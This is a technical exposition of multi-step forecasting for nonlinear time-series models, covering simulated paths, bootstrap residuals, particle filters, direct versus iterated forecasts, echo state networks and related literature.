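The standard error of the simulated mean, σ/√N, does not depend directly on the number of variables in the integral. For the network with ten inputs, a forecast four quarters ahead would take 21³⁰ evaluations on a grid, but a simulation with 1,000 paths takes only 3,000 state updates.

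Simulation needs a moderate standard deviation σ across paths. For the process z(t+1) = z(t)² + ε(t+1), starting from z(T) = 0 with standard normal noise, the four-step mean is 127. The forecaster can estimate it by averaging z(T+3)² across simulated paths, but this quantity has a standard deviation of about 1,525. With 1,000 paths the standard error is 48, and most simulated averages fall below 127 because rare paths with very large values account for much of the mean. An echo state network avoids this problem because its state is bounded.

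When forecasts are judged by mean squared error, 1,000 simulated paths are usually enough. If the future value has conditional variance σ², the average of N draws has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/N), so with 1,000 paths the error is only 0.1% above its minimum. Comparing two models whose forecasts differ slightly requires much more precision.

### Getting more from each path

The easiest improvement is to leave out the last draw. The model gives the exact mean of the next value once a path reaches one step before the target date, so the forecaster can average those means across paths instead of averaging drawn values. Li and He (2013) compute their bootstrap forecasts this way in *Forecasting with Vector Nonlinear Time Series Models*. Wu and Politis also draw the last innovation, which is necessary for an interval but not for the mean.

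The variance of a drawn value is the sum of the variance of its one-step mean across paths and the average variance around that mean. Averaging the one-step means instead of the drawn values removes the second part. Step 5 of the procedure above does this for the noise in y. In the recurrent unit, the forecaster can also average the means of the next state, which are given by erf(x).

A second improvement is to use antithetic draws, which pair each path with another whose innovations have the opposite signs. If one path comes out too high, its partner tends to come out too low. At two steps, the results of paired paths have a correlation of −0.75. As a result, 500 pairs give a standard error of 0.0075, half that of 1,000 independent paths.

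The next table shows the standard error of the three-step forecast with 1,000 paths, assuming the noise in y has a standard deviation of 1.

| What the forecaster averages | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Drawn values of y(T+3) | 0.037 |
| States x(T+2) | 0.019 |
| One-step means erf(x(T+1)) | 0.014 |
| One-step means, 500 antithetic pairs | 0.008 |

Averaging drawn values of y would take about 19 times as many paths to match the last row.

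Antithetic draws reduce simulation error when the forecast mostly rises or mostly falls with the innovation. In a linear model, the errors of each pair cancel completely. For the squaring process, ε² is the same for ε and −ε, so at two steps 1,000 paths in pairs are only as accurate as 500 independent ones. The method also requires a symmetric innovation distribution. With a single series of skewed residuals, the forecaster can instead pair the smallest residual with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on.

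A forecaster comparing two models should use the same draws for both. Suppose the alternative to the recurrent unit has a coefficient of 1.8 instead of 2. Its two-step mean is 0.475, so the true difference in means is 0.045. With 1,000 separate draws for each model, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.022. With common draws, the standard error is 0.0008, because a draw that raises one forecast raises the other by nearly as much.

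### Normal draws and resampled residuals

A forecaster can either draw innovations from a normal distribution with an estimated variance or bootstrap them by drawing from the model's past residuals with replacement. According to lecture slides from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), the bootstrap is slightly less accurate but requires no assumptions about the distribution.

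The recurrent unit shows the size of this trade-off. Suppose the forecaster knows the model and has observed 100 past innovations. If the innovations are normal, drawing from a normal distribution with their estimated variance gives the two-step forecast a standard error of 0.0155, and resampling them gives 0.0173. If they are instead −2 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 otherwise, the correct forecast is 0.557, but normal draws with the right variance give 0.521. Wrongly assuming normality therefore biases the forecast by 0.036, which is much more than the 0.0018 reduction in standard error from correctly assuming it.

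The standard error is 0.0173 only if the forecaster centres the residuals by subtracting their average. Without centring, it is 0.047, because any chance deviation of the average from zero shifts every simulated path in the same direction.

In *Multi-step Prediction for Nonlinear Autoregressive Models Based on Empirical Distributions*, Guo, Bai and An (1999) gave an early justification for using residuals. They showed that forecasts based on the empirical distribution are asymptotically equivalent to the exact multi-step mean.

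In short samples the residuals also need rescaling, because the weights are fitted to make them small and they are therefore too small on average. With 30 weights, 120 observations and no ridge penalty, their variance is about 75% of the innovation variance. In the recurrent unit, the same 25% shortfall in variance would raise the two-step forecast from 0.5205 to 0.550.

Wu and Politis use leave-one-out residuals, which they call predictive residuals. They re-estimate the model without observation t and then measure its error at t. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty doesn't require refitting, because the leave-one-out residual equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h(t), where the leverage h(t) measures how strongly observation t affects its own fitted value.

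The variance of these residuals is too large. In the example it is about 133% of the innovation variance, and the two-step forecast would be 0.487. Dividing by the square root of 1 − h(t) gives approximately the right variance and is better for forecasting the mean. The wider residuals suit intervals, because their extra spread partly makes up for uncertainty about the parameters.

### Several series and dependent residuals

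A model with several inputs needs a vector of innovations for each period. Li and He point out that drawing each element separately from its own residuals loses the dependence between series. The forecaster can keep this dependence by picking a past date at random and using all the residuals from that date. If the draws are normal, they should come from a multivariate normal distribution with the estimated covariance matrix.

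The correlation affects the mean because the innovations are added together inside the nonlinear function. Suppose e in the recurrent unit is the sum of two input innovations, each with variance 1/3, and their correlation is 0.5. The sum has variance 1/3 + 1/3 + 2 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 1. Drawing the two innovations independently would reduce this variance to 2/3 and raise the two-step forecast from 0.5205 to 0.561. If the two inputs entered with opposite signs, independent draws would overstate the variance.

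Li and He find a similar term in a smooth-transition model, whose coefficients move gradually between two sets of values as one of the series changes. The two-step forecast contains the expected product of next period's innovations and the transition function, which depends on those innovations. If consumption and income innovations are correlated and income drives the transition, drawing the two innovations separately leaves out part of this expected product.

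Picking dates at random also assumes that the innovations are independent over time. If the residuals are autocorrelated, the forecaster can draw blocks of consecutive residuals to preserve the pattern within each block. However, a randomly chosen block does not depend on the latest residual. For example, if the autocorrelation is 0.5 and the latest residual is 2, the expected next innovation is 1, but draws from random blocks average zero.

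When the residuals are autocorrelated, Li and He fit a vector autoregression to them and resample that model's own residuals, which should be close to independent. They then build up the future errors recursively from the latest ones. This changes even the one-step forecast, since the next error no longer has mean zero. Autocorrelated residuals may also mean that the state omits something predictable, in which case it is better to improve the model than the bootstrap.

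Residuals can be uncorrelated and still have a variance that changes over time. Wu and Politis divide each residual by the model's standard deviation for its date, resample the standardised residuals, and multiply each draw by the standard deviation that the simulated path implies. The simulated shocks are therefore larger in volatile periods of the path than in calm ones.

### Consistency when the model is estimated

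With an estimated model, more paths bring the average closer to the mean of the fitted model, not the true one. Wu and Politis prove that the distribution of bootstrap values converges to the true conditional distribution at every horizon as the sample grows. The main conditions are that

- the model has the correct functional form and consistent parameter estimates,
- the innovations are independent and have a density that is positive everywhere,
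- the process is not explosive, which holds if the conditional mean is at most λ times the largest of the recent values in absolute size, plus a constant, with λ below 1.

One test of the method used the series X(t) = 0.2 + log(0.5 + |X(t−1)|) + ε(t), with 400 observations and 5,000 replications. Simulation from the true model gave a mean squared error of 0.960 at one step and 1.215 at five. The bootstrap, which estimates both the parameters and the innovation distribution, gave 0.964 and 1.218.

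Part of this small gap is simulation error. At four steps, the mean squared difference between the two sets of forecasts was 0.0039. Each forecast was the average of 1,000 simulated values with a variance of about 1.2, so if the draws were independent, simulation error accounts for about 0.0024 of that difference.

Later work drops the assumption of a known functional form. In *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, Politis and Wu (2023) estimate the mean and variance with kernel averages, which predict from the outcomes that followed similar past values. They show that the point forecasts are consistent. But kernel averages are biased where the function curves, and the intervals must be corrected for this bias to reflect estimation error properly.

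*Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, 2026) extends the consistency result to neural networks that predict a series from a fixed number of its own lags. The proof requires the network to grow slowly with the sample and limits how steep its function can be. Wu also restricts the analysis to networks with fewer parameters than observations. An echo state network with 120 state variables and 120 quarterly observations does not meet these conditions, and its state depends on the whole past instead of a fixed number of lags. The theorem therefore does not cover recurrent networks, although it is encouraging for them.

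### Drawing the parameters first

To include parameter uncertainty, a forecaster can start each path by drawing a set of parameters from a distribution that describes the estimation error, and then draw the innovations. The parameters must stay fixed along the path, because redrawing them every period would treat them as coefficients that change at random.

The parameter draws can come from a Bayesian posterior or from re-estimating the model on artificial data. The posterior is easy to draw from in ridge regression. If the penalty represents a zero-mean normal prior on the weights, the posterior is normal, centred at the ridge estimate, with covariance σ²(X′X + λI)⁻¹, where σ² is the error variance.

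In an echo state network, uncertainty about V changes the mean forecast because V enters the tanh, but uncertainty about W alone does not, because W multiplies the final state linearly. In the recurrent unit, a standard deviation of 0.5 around the coefficient of 2 lowers the two-step forecast from 0.5205 to 0.514.

Intervals need the correction more than point forecasts do. Wu and Politis construct them as follows:

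1. Generate an artificial series as long as the real one from the fitted model and resampled residuals.
2. Re-estimate the model on this series.
3. Replace the last artificial values with the real ones, so that the forecast starts from the actual present.
4. Simulate one future value with the original model, forecast it with the re-estimated model, and record the error.
5. Repeat many times and add the quantiles of these errors to the real forecast.

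The next table shows how often 95% intervals contained the outcome five steps ahead for one of the harder test models, X(t) = log(10 + 5e^(0.9X(t−1))) + ε(t). The simple intervals use quantiles of the simulated values and ordinary residuals. The refitted intervals follow the procedure's five steps with leave-one-out residuals.

| Observations | Simple bootstrap | Refitted bootstrap | True model |
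|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.3% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| 400 | 93.9% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

With 50 observations, refitting recovers about half of the shortfall, but it takes a lot of computation. Wu and Politis use 1,000 artificial series with 1,000 paths each, which makes a million paths per forecast. Each refit of an echo state network is a ridge regression, while the networks in Wu's paper require full retraining.

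### When the present state is uncertain

The paths above all start from the same x(T), which is correct for an echo state network with complete data. If some of the latest inputs are not yet available, the forecaster has to draw them too. In a stochastic nonlinear model, the forecaster also has to draw x(T) from its distribution given the data.

The particle filter supplies these starting points as weighted draws, called particles. It begins with draws from an initial distribution and processes the data one period at a time:

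1. Move every particle forward with the state equation and a newly drawn shock.
2. Multiply its weight by the probability density of the new observation if that particle were the true state.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set with replacement in proportion to the weights, and make the weights equal again.

After the last observation, the forecaster repeats only the first step. The weights stay fixed because no new data arrive, and the forecast is the weighted average of the target's mean across particles.

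In an example with three equally weighted particles at −1, 0 and 1, the forecaster observes 0.8, which is the state plus a standard normal error. The densities of this observation given each particle are 0.079, 0.290 and 0.391, so the new weights are 0.10, 0.38 and 0.51. If the state follows the recurrent unit, its mean next period is the weighted average of erf(−1), erf(0) and erf(1), which is 0.346. Applying erf to the weighted average of the particles, 0.411, would instead give 0.439.

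In *Nonparametric multi-step prediction in nonlinear state space dynamic systems*, Vila (2011) constructs a particle estimate of the state's density several steps beyond the end of the data and shows that the estimates of the density and its mean are consistent. Like the other convergence results for known models, this one holds as the number of particles grows and assumes the model is correct.

Particle filters work poorly when the state has many elements, because a particle keeps its weight only if it fits the new observation in every dimension. Suppose the elements are independent, each with variance 1, and the forecaster observes each one with an error of variance 1. A common measure of the number of useful particles is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With observations of typical size, a single update multiplies this number by about 0.62 for each element.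 With five elements, 9% of the particles remain useful, or 920 out of 10,000. With 30 elements, fewer than one in a million do, so one particle holds nearly all the weight.

When a few particles carry most of the weight, resampling does not solve the problem because it mostly copies those particles. Having few factors helps dynamic factor models, but a large panel of precise observations can still concentrate the weights. If the model is linear once the regime is known, the forecaster can draw only the regimes and run a Kalman filter for each simulated regime path, which greatly reduces the space the particles have to cover.

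### Intervals, skewness and separate peaks

The same paths describe the rest of the forecast distribution. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated values give a 90% interval, as long as the paths include the last innovation. For the state x(T+1) in the recurrent unit, this interval runs from −0.48 to 0.99. It extends much further below the mean of 0.5205 than above it, an asymmetry that a normal approximation would miss.

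According to the EPFL slides, forecast distributions from nonlinear models can have several peaks. Two periods ahead, the state x(T+2) has a 63% chance of being above 0.5 and a 12% chance of being below −0.5, and its density has a peak at each end of the range. At long horizons the peaks are equally high, and the conditional mean, zero, is the least likely value. It still minimises the expected squared error, but a forecaster who reports only the mean leaves out that the state will probably be far from it.

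Estimating a percentile as precisely as the mean takes more simulated paths. For a normal distribution, the simulated 5th percentile has slightly more than twice the standard error of the simulated mean, so it takes more than four times as many paths.

Complete paths also let forecasters estimate quantities that depend on several periods. For example, the share of paths in which GDP falls for two consecutive quarters estimates the probability of that event, which separate forecasts for each quarter cannot provide. With paths of monthly output, forecasters also do not need the approximate weights that convert monthly growth into quarterly growth. They can add up the monthly levels on each path, compute exact quarterly growth, and average it across paths.

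### Simulation error and model error

A simulated forecast can differ from the true conditional mean because of simulation error and model error. Simulation error is the difference between the simulated average and the fitted model's mean, and it shrinks as the number of paths grows. Model error is the difference between the fitted model's mean and the true mean, which more paths do not reduce. In the example with skewed innovations, going from 1,000 to 100,000 paths reduces the standard error from about 0.015 to 0.0015, but drawing the innovations from a normal distribution still leaves a model error of 0.036.

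Repeating the simulation with new random numbers measures only simulation error. Two runs that agree closely may both be wrong, and forecasters can detect this only by comparing past forecasts with outcomes.

Wu's experiments show that simulation error can be much smaller than the error from the fitted model. In one experiment, the series depends on the sine of the sum of its last ten values, and the sample has only 50 observations. With 5,000 paths per forecast, the mean squared error at five steps was 1.49 for a neural network and 2.84 for a kernel estimator. Simulation error contributes only about 0.0003 to the neural network's figure, so the gap comes almost entirely from the fitted models.

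Wu also applied the network to seven yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition, using the latest 100 observations of each. With one lag, the refitted intervals contained 89% of the outcomes. With ten lags, they contained 62%, and the simple intervals contained 51%. Refitting captures little of the error that real data add when the model itself is wrong, because it measures how much the estimates vary if the fitted model is true.

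## Fitting a separate model for each horizon

A simulated forecast is only as good as its model of the innovations and the future inputs. A direct forecast requires neither, because it learns the relation between present information and the value h periods later from past examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every past date t up to T − h, pair the information available at t with the later value y(t+h).
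2. Fit a function gₕ to these pairs by least squares.
3. Apply gₕ to the information available at T.
4. Repeat for each horizon, fitting a new function each time.

The conditional mean minimises the expected squared error, so fitting gₕ by least squares recovers it at horizon h, given enough data and a flexible enough gₕ. Each y(t+h) reflects one real draw of the innovations between t and t+h, so averaging over past outcomes replaces the integral over future innovations.

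In the recurrent unit x(t+1) = S(2x(t) + e(t+1)), the two-step regression estimates erf(x), which is flatter than the noise-free update S(2x) that plug-in iteration uses. Its slope at zero is 1.13 instead of 1.60, and its value at x = 1 is 0.843 instead of 0.954. The three-step target has a slope of 1.05 at zero, and at long horizons the target is a flat line at the long-run mean. A forecaster who fits each horizon separately can reproduce this flattening without knowing anything about the noise.

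The drawback is that the forecaster cannot generate more past data. Suppose the noise in y has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster averages the two-step outcomes of n past periods in which the state was close to 0.5. The average has a variance of 1.223/n. The plug-in forecast from the true model misses the conditional mean by 0.162, so it has a smaller expected squared error than the average if n is below 47.

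### Refitting an echo state network

Direct forecasting is particularly simple with an echo state network, because only the output weights are estimated. The forecaster computes the states once, moves the targets further ahead, and solves

Wₕ = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′Yₕ,

where the rows of X are x(1), …, x(T−h) and the rows of Yₕ are y(1+h), …, y(T). The forecast is Wₕ′x(T). With h = 1 this is the ridge regression that Ballarin and colleagues use. Four horizons require four sets of weights, but no input equation, closed loop or innovation distribution. The method also drops the assumption that the state contains everything that helps to predict the inputs. If the state omits something useful, the regression still estimates the best forecast that is linear in the state.

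The forecaster should choose the penalty λ separately for each horizon, using h-step validation errors. For each validation forecast, the training pairs should include only outcomes known at the forecast date.

The random weights and the leak rate stay the same at every horizon, so each forecast is a weighted sum of the same state elements, and only the weights in the sum can change. The recurrent unit has one element, so the direct forecast must be a straight line, wx(T). At two steps, the best w is about 0.89, averaged over the states that the unit visits.

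| Present state | Conditional mean | Direct, straight line | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.521 | 0.44 | 0.683 |
| 0.8 | 0.742 | 0.71 | 0.890 |

The straight line cannot follow the curve of erf, but in both rows it is closer to the conditional mean than the plug-in forecast.

A larger network has more curves to combine, which Ballarin and colleagues note generally allows a better approximation. They also point out that in related regression methods, the number of terms must grow more slowly than the sample for the estimates to be consistent. They consider this comparison only qualitative because it ignores the network's dynamics. A leak rate that suits one-step forecasts may also discard slow-moving information that matters a year ahead. In that case, the forecaster can draw a different network for the longer horizon.

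### The costs of direct fitting

A direct regression for horizon h has h − 1 fewer pairs than a one-step regression. With 120 quarterly observations and one lag, there are 119 pairs for the one-step regression and 116 for the four-step regression, so the loss is small. With 50 observations and two lags, the number falls from 48 at one step to 39 at ten steps.

Overlapping errors are a bigger problem. If y(t+1) = ay(t) + ε(t+1), the two-step error from date t is ε(t+2) + aε(t+1), and the two-step error from date t+1 is ε(t+3) + aε(t+2). Both contain ε(t+2), so they are correlated, with a correlation of 0.49 when a = 0.8. The pairs therefore carry less information than the same number of independent observations, and the usual standard errors are generally wrong.

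The overlap also affects model selection. *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting* (Ben Taieb and Atiya, 2016) cites a proof by Hansen that standard criteria, including Akaike's and leave-one-out validation, penalise extra parameters too little in multi-step models. Hansen recommends leaving out h observations at a time instead.

Because the forecaster fits each horizon separately, the forecasts may not form a plausible path. Estimation errors can make forecast growth jump up in one quarter and down in the next with no basis in the data. Ridge regression weights are linear in the target, however, so if the forecaster uses the same dates, states and penalty in every regression, a direct forecast of the sum of four quarterly growth rates equals the sum of the four direct forecasts. This equality no longer holds if the penalty differs across horizons.

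Separate forecasts also give no joint distribution of the path. As a partial remedy, the forecaster can record the errors at all horizons from each past forecast date, then repeatedly draw the full set from a randomly chosen date and add it to the current forecasts. This assumes that the error distribution does not depend on the current state, but in the recurrent unit the errors are more skewed when the state is near 1 or −1.

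### Bias and variance

As a common rule, direct forecasts have low bias and high variance, and iterated forecasts the reverse. Bias is the difference between the conditional mean and the average forecast over many possible training samples. Variance measures how much the forecast changes across samples. The expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the unavoidable noise.

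Plug-in iteration is biased even if the forecaster knows the one-step function exactly, because it ignores the noise. Ben Taieb and Atiya derive this bias at two steps with the Taylor expansion introduced earlier, and note that direct fitting avoids it when the training set is very large. Simulating from the correct model also removes this bias, so direct fitting is less biased than simulation only when the one-step model or its innovation distribution is wrong.

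The variance of an iterated forecast depends on the slope of the fitted function, because applying the function again multiplies any first-step error by that slope. If the function also curves, the sampling variance of the first-step error shifts the average forecast, just as the variance of an innovation does, and can therefore create bias.

Ben Taieb and Atiya tested the rule on three artificial processes: a linear autoregression, a smooth-transition model and a small neural network. They generated 2,000 training series of each length (50, 100 and 400 observations) and fitted nearest-neighbour models and neural networks to them. Contrary to the rule, iterated forecasts generally had the highest variance, and their bias was sometimes the highest and sometimes the lowest. Direct forecasts improved relative to the others as the series lengthened, and with 400 observations they generally had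 the lowest bias. Iteration did well with neural networks when the true process was linear or a small neural network, because the fitted model could reproduce the process.

### What linear theory implies

In a correctly specified linear model, the variance part of the rule does hold. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, prove that if the forecaster observes the whole state, iterating a one-step model has the smallest estimation error in large samples and direct fitting the largest. For two-step forecasts from a first-order autoregression with coefficient a and noise variance σ², their formulas imply that estimation adds 4a²σ²/N to the squared error of the iterated forecast and (1 + 3a²)σ²/N to that of the direct one, where N is the number of observations. The iterated error is smaller whenever |a| <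 1.

The next table shows the additional error with 120 observations, as a percentage of the squared error that would remain if the forecaster knew a.

| Horizon | Iterated, a = 0.5 | Direct, a = 0.5 | Iterated, a = 0.9 | Direct, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83% | 0.83% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 1.17% | 1.49% | 1.58% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.36% | 2.36% | 2.90% |

The differences are small with one coefficient but grow with the number of parameters. In a single series, they disappear as the coefficient a approaches 1, but with several series they remain if any eigenvalue of the transition matrix stays below 1.

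The ranking reverses in favor of direct forecasts when the model treats an incomplete or noisy observation as the whole state. Suppose a series is the sum of a factor with persistence 0.8 and variance 1 and measurement noise with variance 1. Noise then makes up half of the series' variance, so a regression on the latest observation has a one-step coefficient of 0.4. Iteration gives 0.4² = 0.16 at two steps, while the correct coefficient is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Iteration halves the coefficient twice to account for noise, but it should be halved only once because the forecast uses only one noisy observation. The iterated forecast's mean squared error is 2.9% higher than the direct forecast's at two steps and 3.4% higher at four.

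A Kalman filter or an ARMA(1,1) model would remove this bias, because both use the older observations to separate the factor from the noise. Direct fitting therefore does better in this example because the one-step model is poor. Somalwar and colleagues give a two-variable example with a different kind of error. The true system has eigenvalues of 0.9, but the one-step regression on a single noisy variable has a coefficient of 0.99, so its iterated forecasts decay far too slowly.

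They found the same pattern in a small nonlinear experiment:

p(t+1) = 0.9p(t) + noise,

q(t+1) = 0.9(q(t) − p(t)²) + noise.

The expected next value of each of the functions 1, p, q and p² is a linear combination of the same four functions, so the conditional mean follows from a matrix power. Iteration was the most accurate method over horizons from 5 to 25 when the forecaster observed all four functions without error, but direct fitting was the most accurate when the forecaster saw only a noisy measurement of q. These results are averages over 200 samples of 300 observations from one system, so they illustrate the theory but do not establish it for nonlinear models in general.

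*Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* reports a similar trade-off for economic models, in which iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the dynamics are misspecified.

### A challenge to the rule

Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, argue that iteration can have lower bias and higher variance than direct fitting, the opposite of the usual rule. They divide the expected squared error into three parts:

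- noise, which no forecast can remove,
- a structural gap, the squared distance between the conditional mean and the best forecast that the class of models can produce,
- estimation variance, the squared distance between that best forecast and the fitted one.

They claim that iterated and direct forecasts from linear models always have the same structural gap. Their proof covers two lags and two steps. If the one-step coefficients are b₁ and b₂, the two-step coefficients are b₁² + b₂ and b₁b₂. Some choice of b₁ and b₂ gives any pair of two-step coefficients, because b₁ solves a cubic equation, which always has a real solution.

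The claim fails with one lag, because the iterated two-step coefficient is then b₁², which cannot be negative. Suppose y(t) = −0.5y(t−2) + ε(t), where ε has variance 1. A direct regression of y(t+2) on y(t) gives the correct coefficient of −0.5 and a mean squared error of 1. The best iterated forecast has a coefficient of zero and a mean squared error of 1.33.

Equal structural gaps also do not imply equal bias in practice, because one-step fitting may not give the best parameters for two-step forecasts. In the earlier moving-average example, the iterated model could produce the correct two-step coefficient of zero, but fitting it at one step gave a two-step coefficient of 0.16.

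For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues use a bilinear example:

ŷ(t+1) = b₁y(t) + b₂y(t−1) + b₃y(t)y(t−1).

Applying the model twice gives five terms:

| Term | Coefficient after two steps |
|---|---|
| y(t) | b₁² + b₂ |
| y(t−1) | b₁b₂ |
| y(t)y(t−1) | b₃(b₁ + b₂) |
| y(t)² | b₁b₃ |
| y(t)²y(t−1) | b₃² |

The paper gives the first two coefficients incorrectly, as b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂. Its description of the simulation repeats the mistake, so the simulated distances between models and true coefficients may also be wrong. The main argument still holds, because iteration produces two terms that a direct model with the original three terms lacks. However, the five coefficients from iteration depend on only three parameters, so they cannot vary freely. Either method can be closer to the truth, depending on the process. A forecaster can also add the two missing terms to the direct model, but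 this increases variance.

### How iteration changes estimation variance

Green and colleagues calculate the variance of an iterated forecast from the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the h-step coefficients with respect to the one-step coefficients. If Σ is the covariance of the estimated one-step coefficients, the covariance of the h-step coefficients is approximately JΣJ′. They weight this covariance by the second moments of the predictors to get the estimation variance of the forecast, then divide by the one-step estimation variance to get the amplification factor.

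In a first-order autoregression the h-step coefficient is aʰ, so J = haʰ⁻¹ and the factor is h²a²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾. With a = 0.8, the factor is 2.56 at two steps, 4.19 at four and 2.81 at eight. With a = 0.5, it is 1 at two steps and 0.25 at four. Iteration can therefore either increase or reduce estimation variance.

Direct fitting also becomes less precise at longer horizons, so a factor above 1 does not mean that iteration has a higher variance than direct fitting. Green and colleagues assume independent errors in their formula for the direct forecast. For the autoregression with a = 0.8, their formula gives a two-step estimation variance of 1.64σ²/N, compared with 2.56σ²/N for the iterated forecast. Accounting for the overlapping errors raises the direct forecast's variance to 2.92σ²/N, which is above the iterated forecast's.

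The test on real data used ETTm1, a standard dataset of electricity transformer readings. Networks with one hidden layer of two units forecast two steps ahead from 50 lags, and each was trained from 50 random seeds. The iterated network had lower training and test errors, but its test error varied more across seeds at every sample size.

The experiment does not compare standard iterated and direct forecasts. The iterated network was trained on two-step errors instead of one-step errors, and the direct network produced both forecasts at once instead of using a separate model for each. The design also favoured iteration, because the two networks had almost the same number of parameters (105 and 108) but the iterated one could use its two hidden units twice. The spread of test errors across seeds mainly measures how sensitive training is to its starting point, whereas estimation variance is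 the spread of forecasts across different samples. The experiment shows that iteration can help a very small network, but it does not confirm the variance formula.

### One model for all horizons

A forecaster can reduce the variance of direct forecasts with the multi-output or joint method, which fits one model with an output for each horizon. The horizons share some of the model's parameters, and the forecaster chooses all the parameters to minimise the sum of squared errors over all horizons.

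An echo state network gives the same forecasts whether the forecaster fits the horizons jointly or separately, provided the dates and penalty are the same. Its hidden weights are random rather than estimated, and each horizon has its own output weights, so minimizing the total penalized squared error is the same as running a separate ridge regression for each horizon. Joint fitting changes the forecasts only when the horizons share estimated parameters, such as the hidden layer of a trained network.

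Ben Taieb and Atiya measure the potential gain from fitting horizons jointly by the number of training errors per parameter. With 50 observations and a network of two inputs and two hidden units, a separate ten-step model has 39 errors for 9 parameters, or 4.3 per parameter. A joint model for ten horizons has 390 errors for 36 parameters, or 10.8 per parameter. The measure overstates the gain because errors at neighbouring horizons share innovations.

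In Ben Taieb and Atiya's simulations, models fitted to all horizons jointly generally had low variance but a large bias at the first few horizons. This is because errors are larger at long horizons and so dominate the sum being minimised. Ben Taieb and Atiya favour fitting each horizon jointly with only the horizons immediately before and after it, which performed well in most of their experiments. Another remedy is to divide the errors at each horizon by their typical size before adding them up.

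### Training a one-step model on multi-step errors

Instead of changing the form of the model, the forecaster can change the errors that it minimises. The model still produces iterated forecasts, but the forecaster chooses its parameters θ to minimise

Σ [y(t+h) − m⁽ʰ⁾(x(t); θ)]²,

where m⁽ʰ⁾ is the result of iterating the model h steps from x(t). The forecaster can choose separate parameters for each horizon or one set that minimises the sum over all horizons.

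In the recurrent unit, fitting a separate model for each horizon can remove the plug-in bias entirely at two steps. Suppose the forecaster replaces the coefficient 2 with an unknown c, so that the plug-in forecast is S(cx(T)). The conditional mean is erf(x(T)), which equals S(√2 x(T)). With enough data, two-step fitting therefore lowers the coefficient from 2 to 1.414, which makes up for the missing noise and gives the correct forecast of 0.5205.

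It does so only at the horizon used for fitting. Iterating once more with c = 1.414 applies erf twice and, as shown earlier, gives too high a three-step forecast. The coefficient is also unsuitable for simulation, because the simulated innovations would flatten the curve a second time, giving a two-step forecast of 0.383.

Somalwar and colleagues prove that when a linear model is correct, this method has more estimation variance than one-step fitting, because multi-step errors contain more noise, but no more than direct fitting. They also prove that when a linear model is misspecified because it includes only part of the state, the method's bias is between those of one-step and direct fitting. In the simulations by Ben Taieb and Atiya, the version with separate parameters for each horizon was never the best method but never performed very badly.

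The method is less convenient for an echo state network. The weights V that predict the inputs enter the tanh at every step of the closed loop, so minimising multi-step errors requires numerical optimisation instead of a ridge regression, and there may be several local minima.

### Correcting an iterated forecast

Another compromise corrects an iterated forecast with direct regressions. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, call this method "rectify". The forecaster makes iterated forecasts from many past dates, subtracts them from the outcomes, and fits a direct model to the errors at each horizon. The final forecast is the iterated forecast plus the predicted error.

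For the recurrent unit at two steps, the correction estimates erf(x) − S(2x), which is −0.162 at x = 0.5. A ridge penalty shrinks a correction fitted to little data toward zero, which leaves the iterated forecast almost unchanged. The same penalty would shrink an ordinary direct forecast toward the long-run mean. The method therefore works best when the iterated forecast is roughly right and its errors follow a simple pattern. *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts* (2014) starts from a linear iterated forecast and builds the correction by boosting, which adds many small regression models one after another.

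Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024) extend this idea into a large family of methods in *Stratify*. Both the base forecast and the correction can be iterated, direct or a mixture in which each horizon's model also takes the forecasts for earlier periods as inputs. Each can also predict several periods at a time. They tested these methods on 18 datasets, with five types of model and horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 periods. In over 84% of 1,080 experiments, the best new combination had a lower squared error than the best existing method. The average reduction ranged from 5% for random forests to 28% for recurrent networks.

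These figures probably overstate what a forecaster would gain. The new combinations greatly outnumber the existing methods, and the minimum of a longer list tends to be lower even by chance. A forecaster also has to choose a combination before seeing the outcomes. The average rankings are more informative. No method was best for every task, but the same combination ranked best on average for four of the five types of model. It used an iterated base that predicts half the horizon at a time, followed by a correction that predicts all periods at once.

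Computation also limits the choice. Running the full set of direct and mixed methods at the 80-period horizon would have required training more than 86,400 transformers, so the complete comparison covers only simple feedforward networks. An echo state network avoids most of this training because each additional horizon needs only another ridge regression.

### Long horizons in time-series foundation models

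Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on many different series so that users can forecast a new series without fitting a model to it. Their developers must also choose between iterated and direct forecasts. Most of these models process patches, which are blocks of consecutive values, instead of single observations.

*Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes multi-step forecasting strategies as ways of dividing up the horizon. To forecast four patches, a model can predict all four at once, predict one at a time and feed each back as input, or predict two and then two more. A horizon of H patches can be divided in 2ᴴ⁻¹ ways, which is 8 for four patches and 512 for ten.

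Current models use several of these schedules. According to *One Patch, Three Roles* (2026), TimesFM, Timer and Timer-XL generate patches one at a time. *Kairos* (2025) predicts several patches in parallel in each round and feeds them back, so errors have fewer rounds in which to accumulate. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) predicts the entire horizon at once, up to a fixed maximum. The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) reports that predicting the whole horizon at once is still common in deep learning, and describes patch-by-patch forecasting as a compromise.

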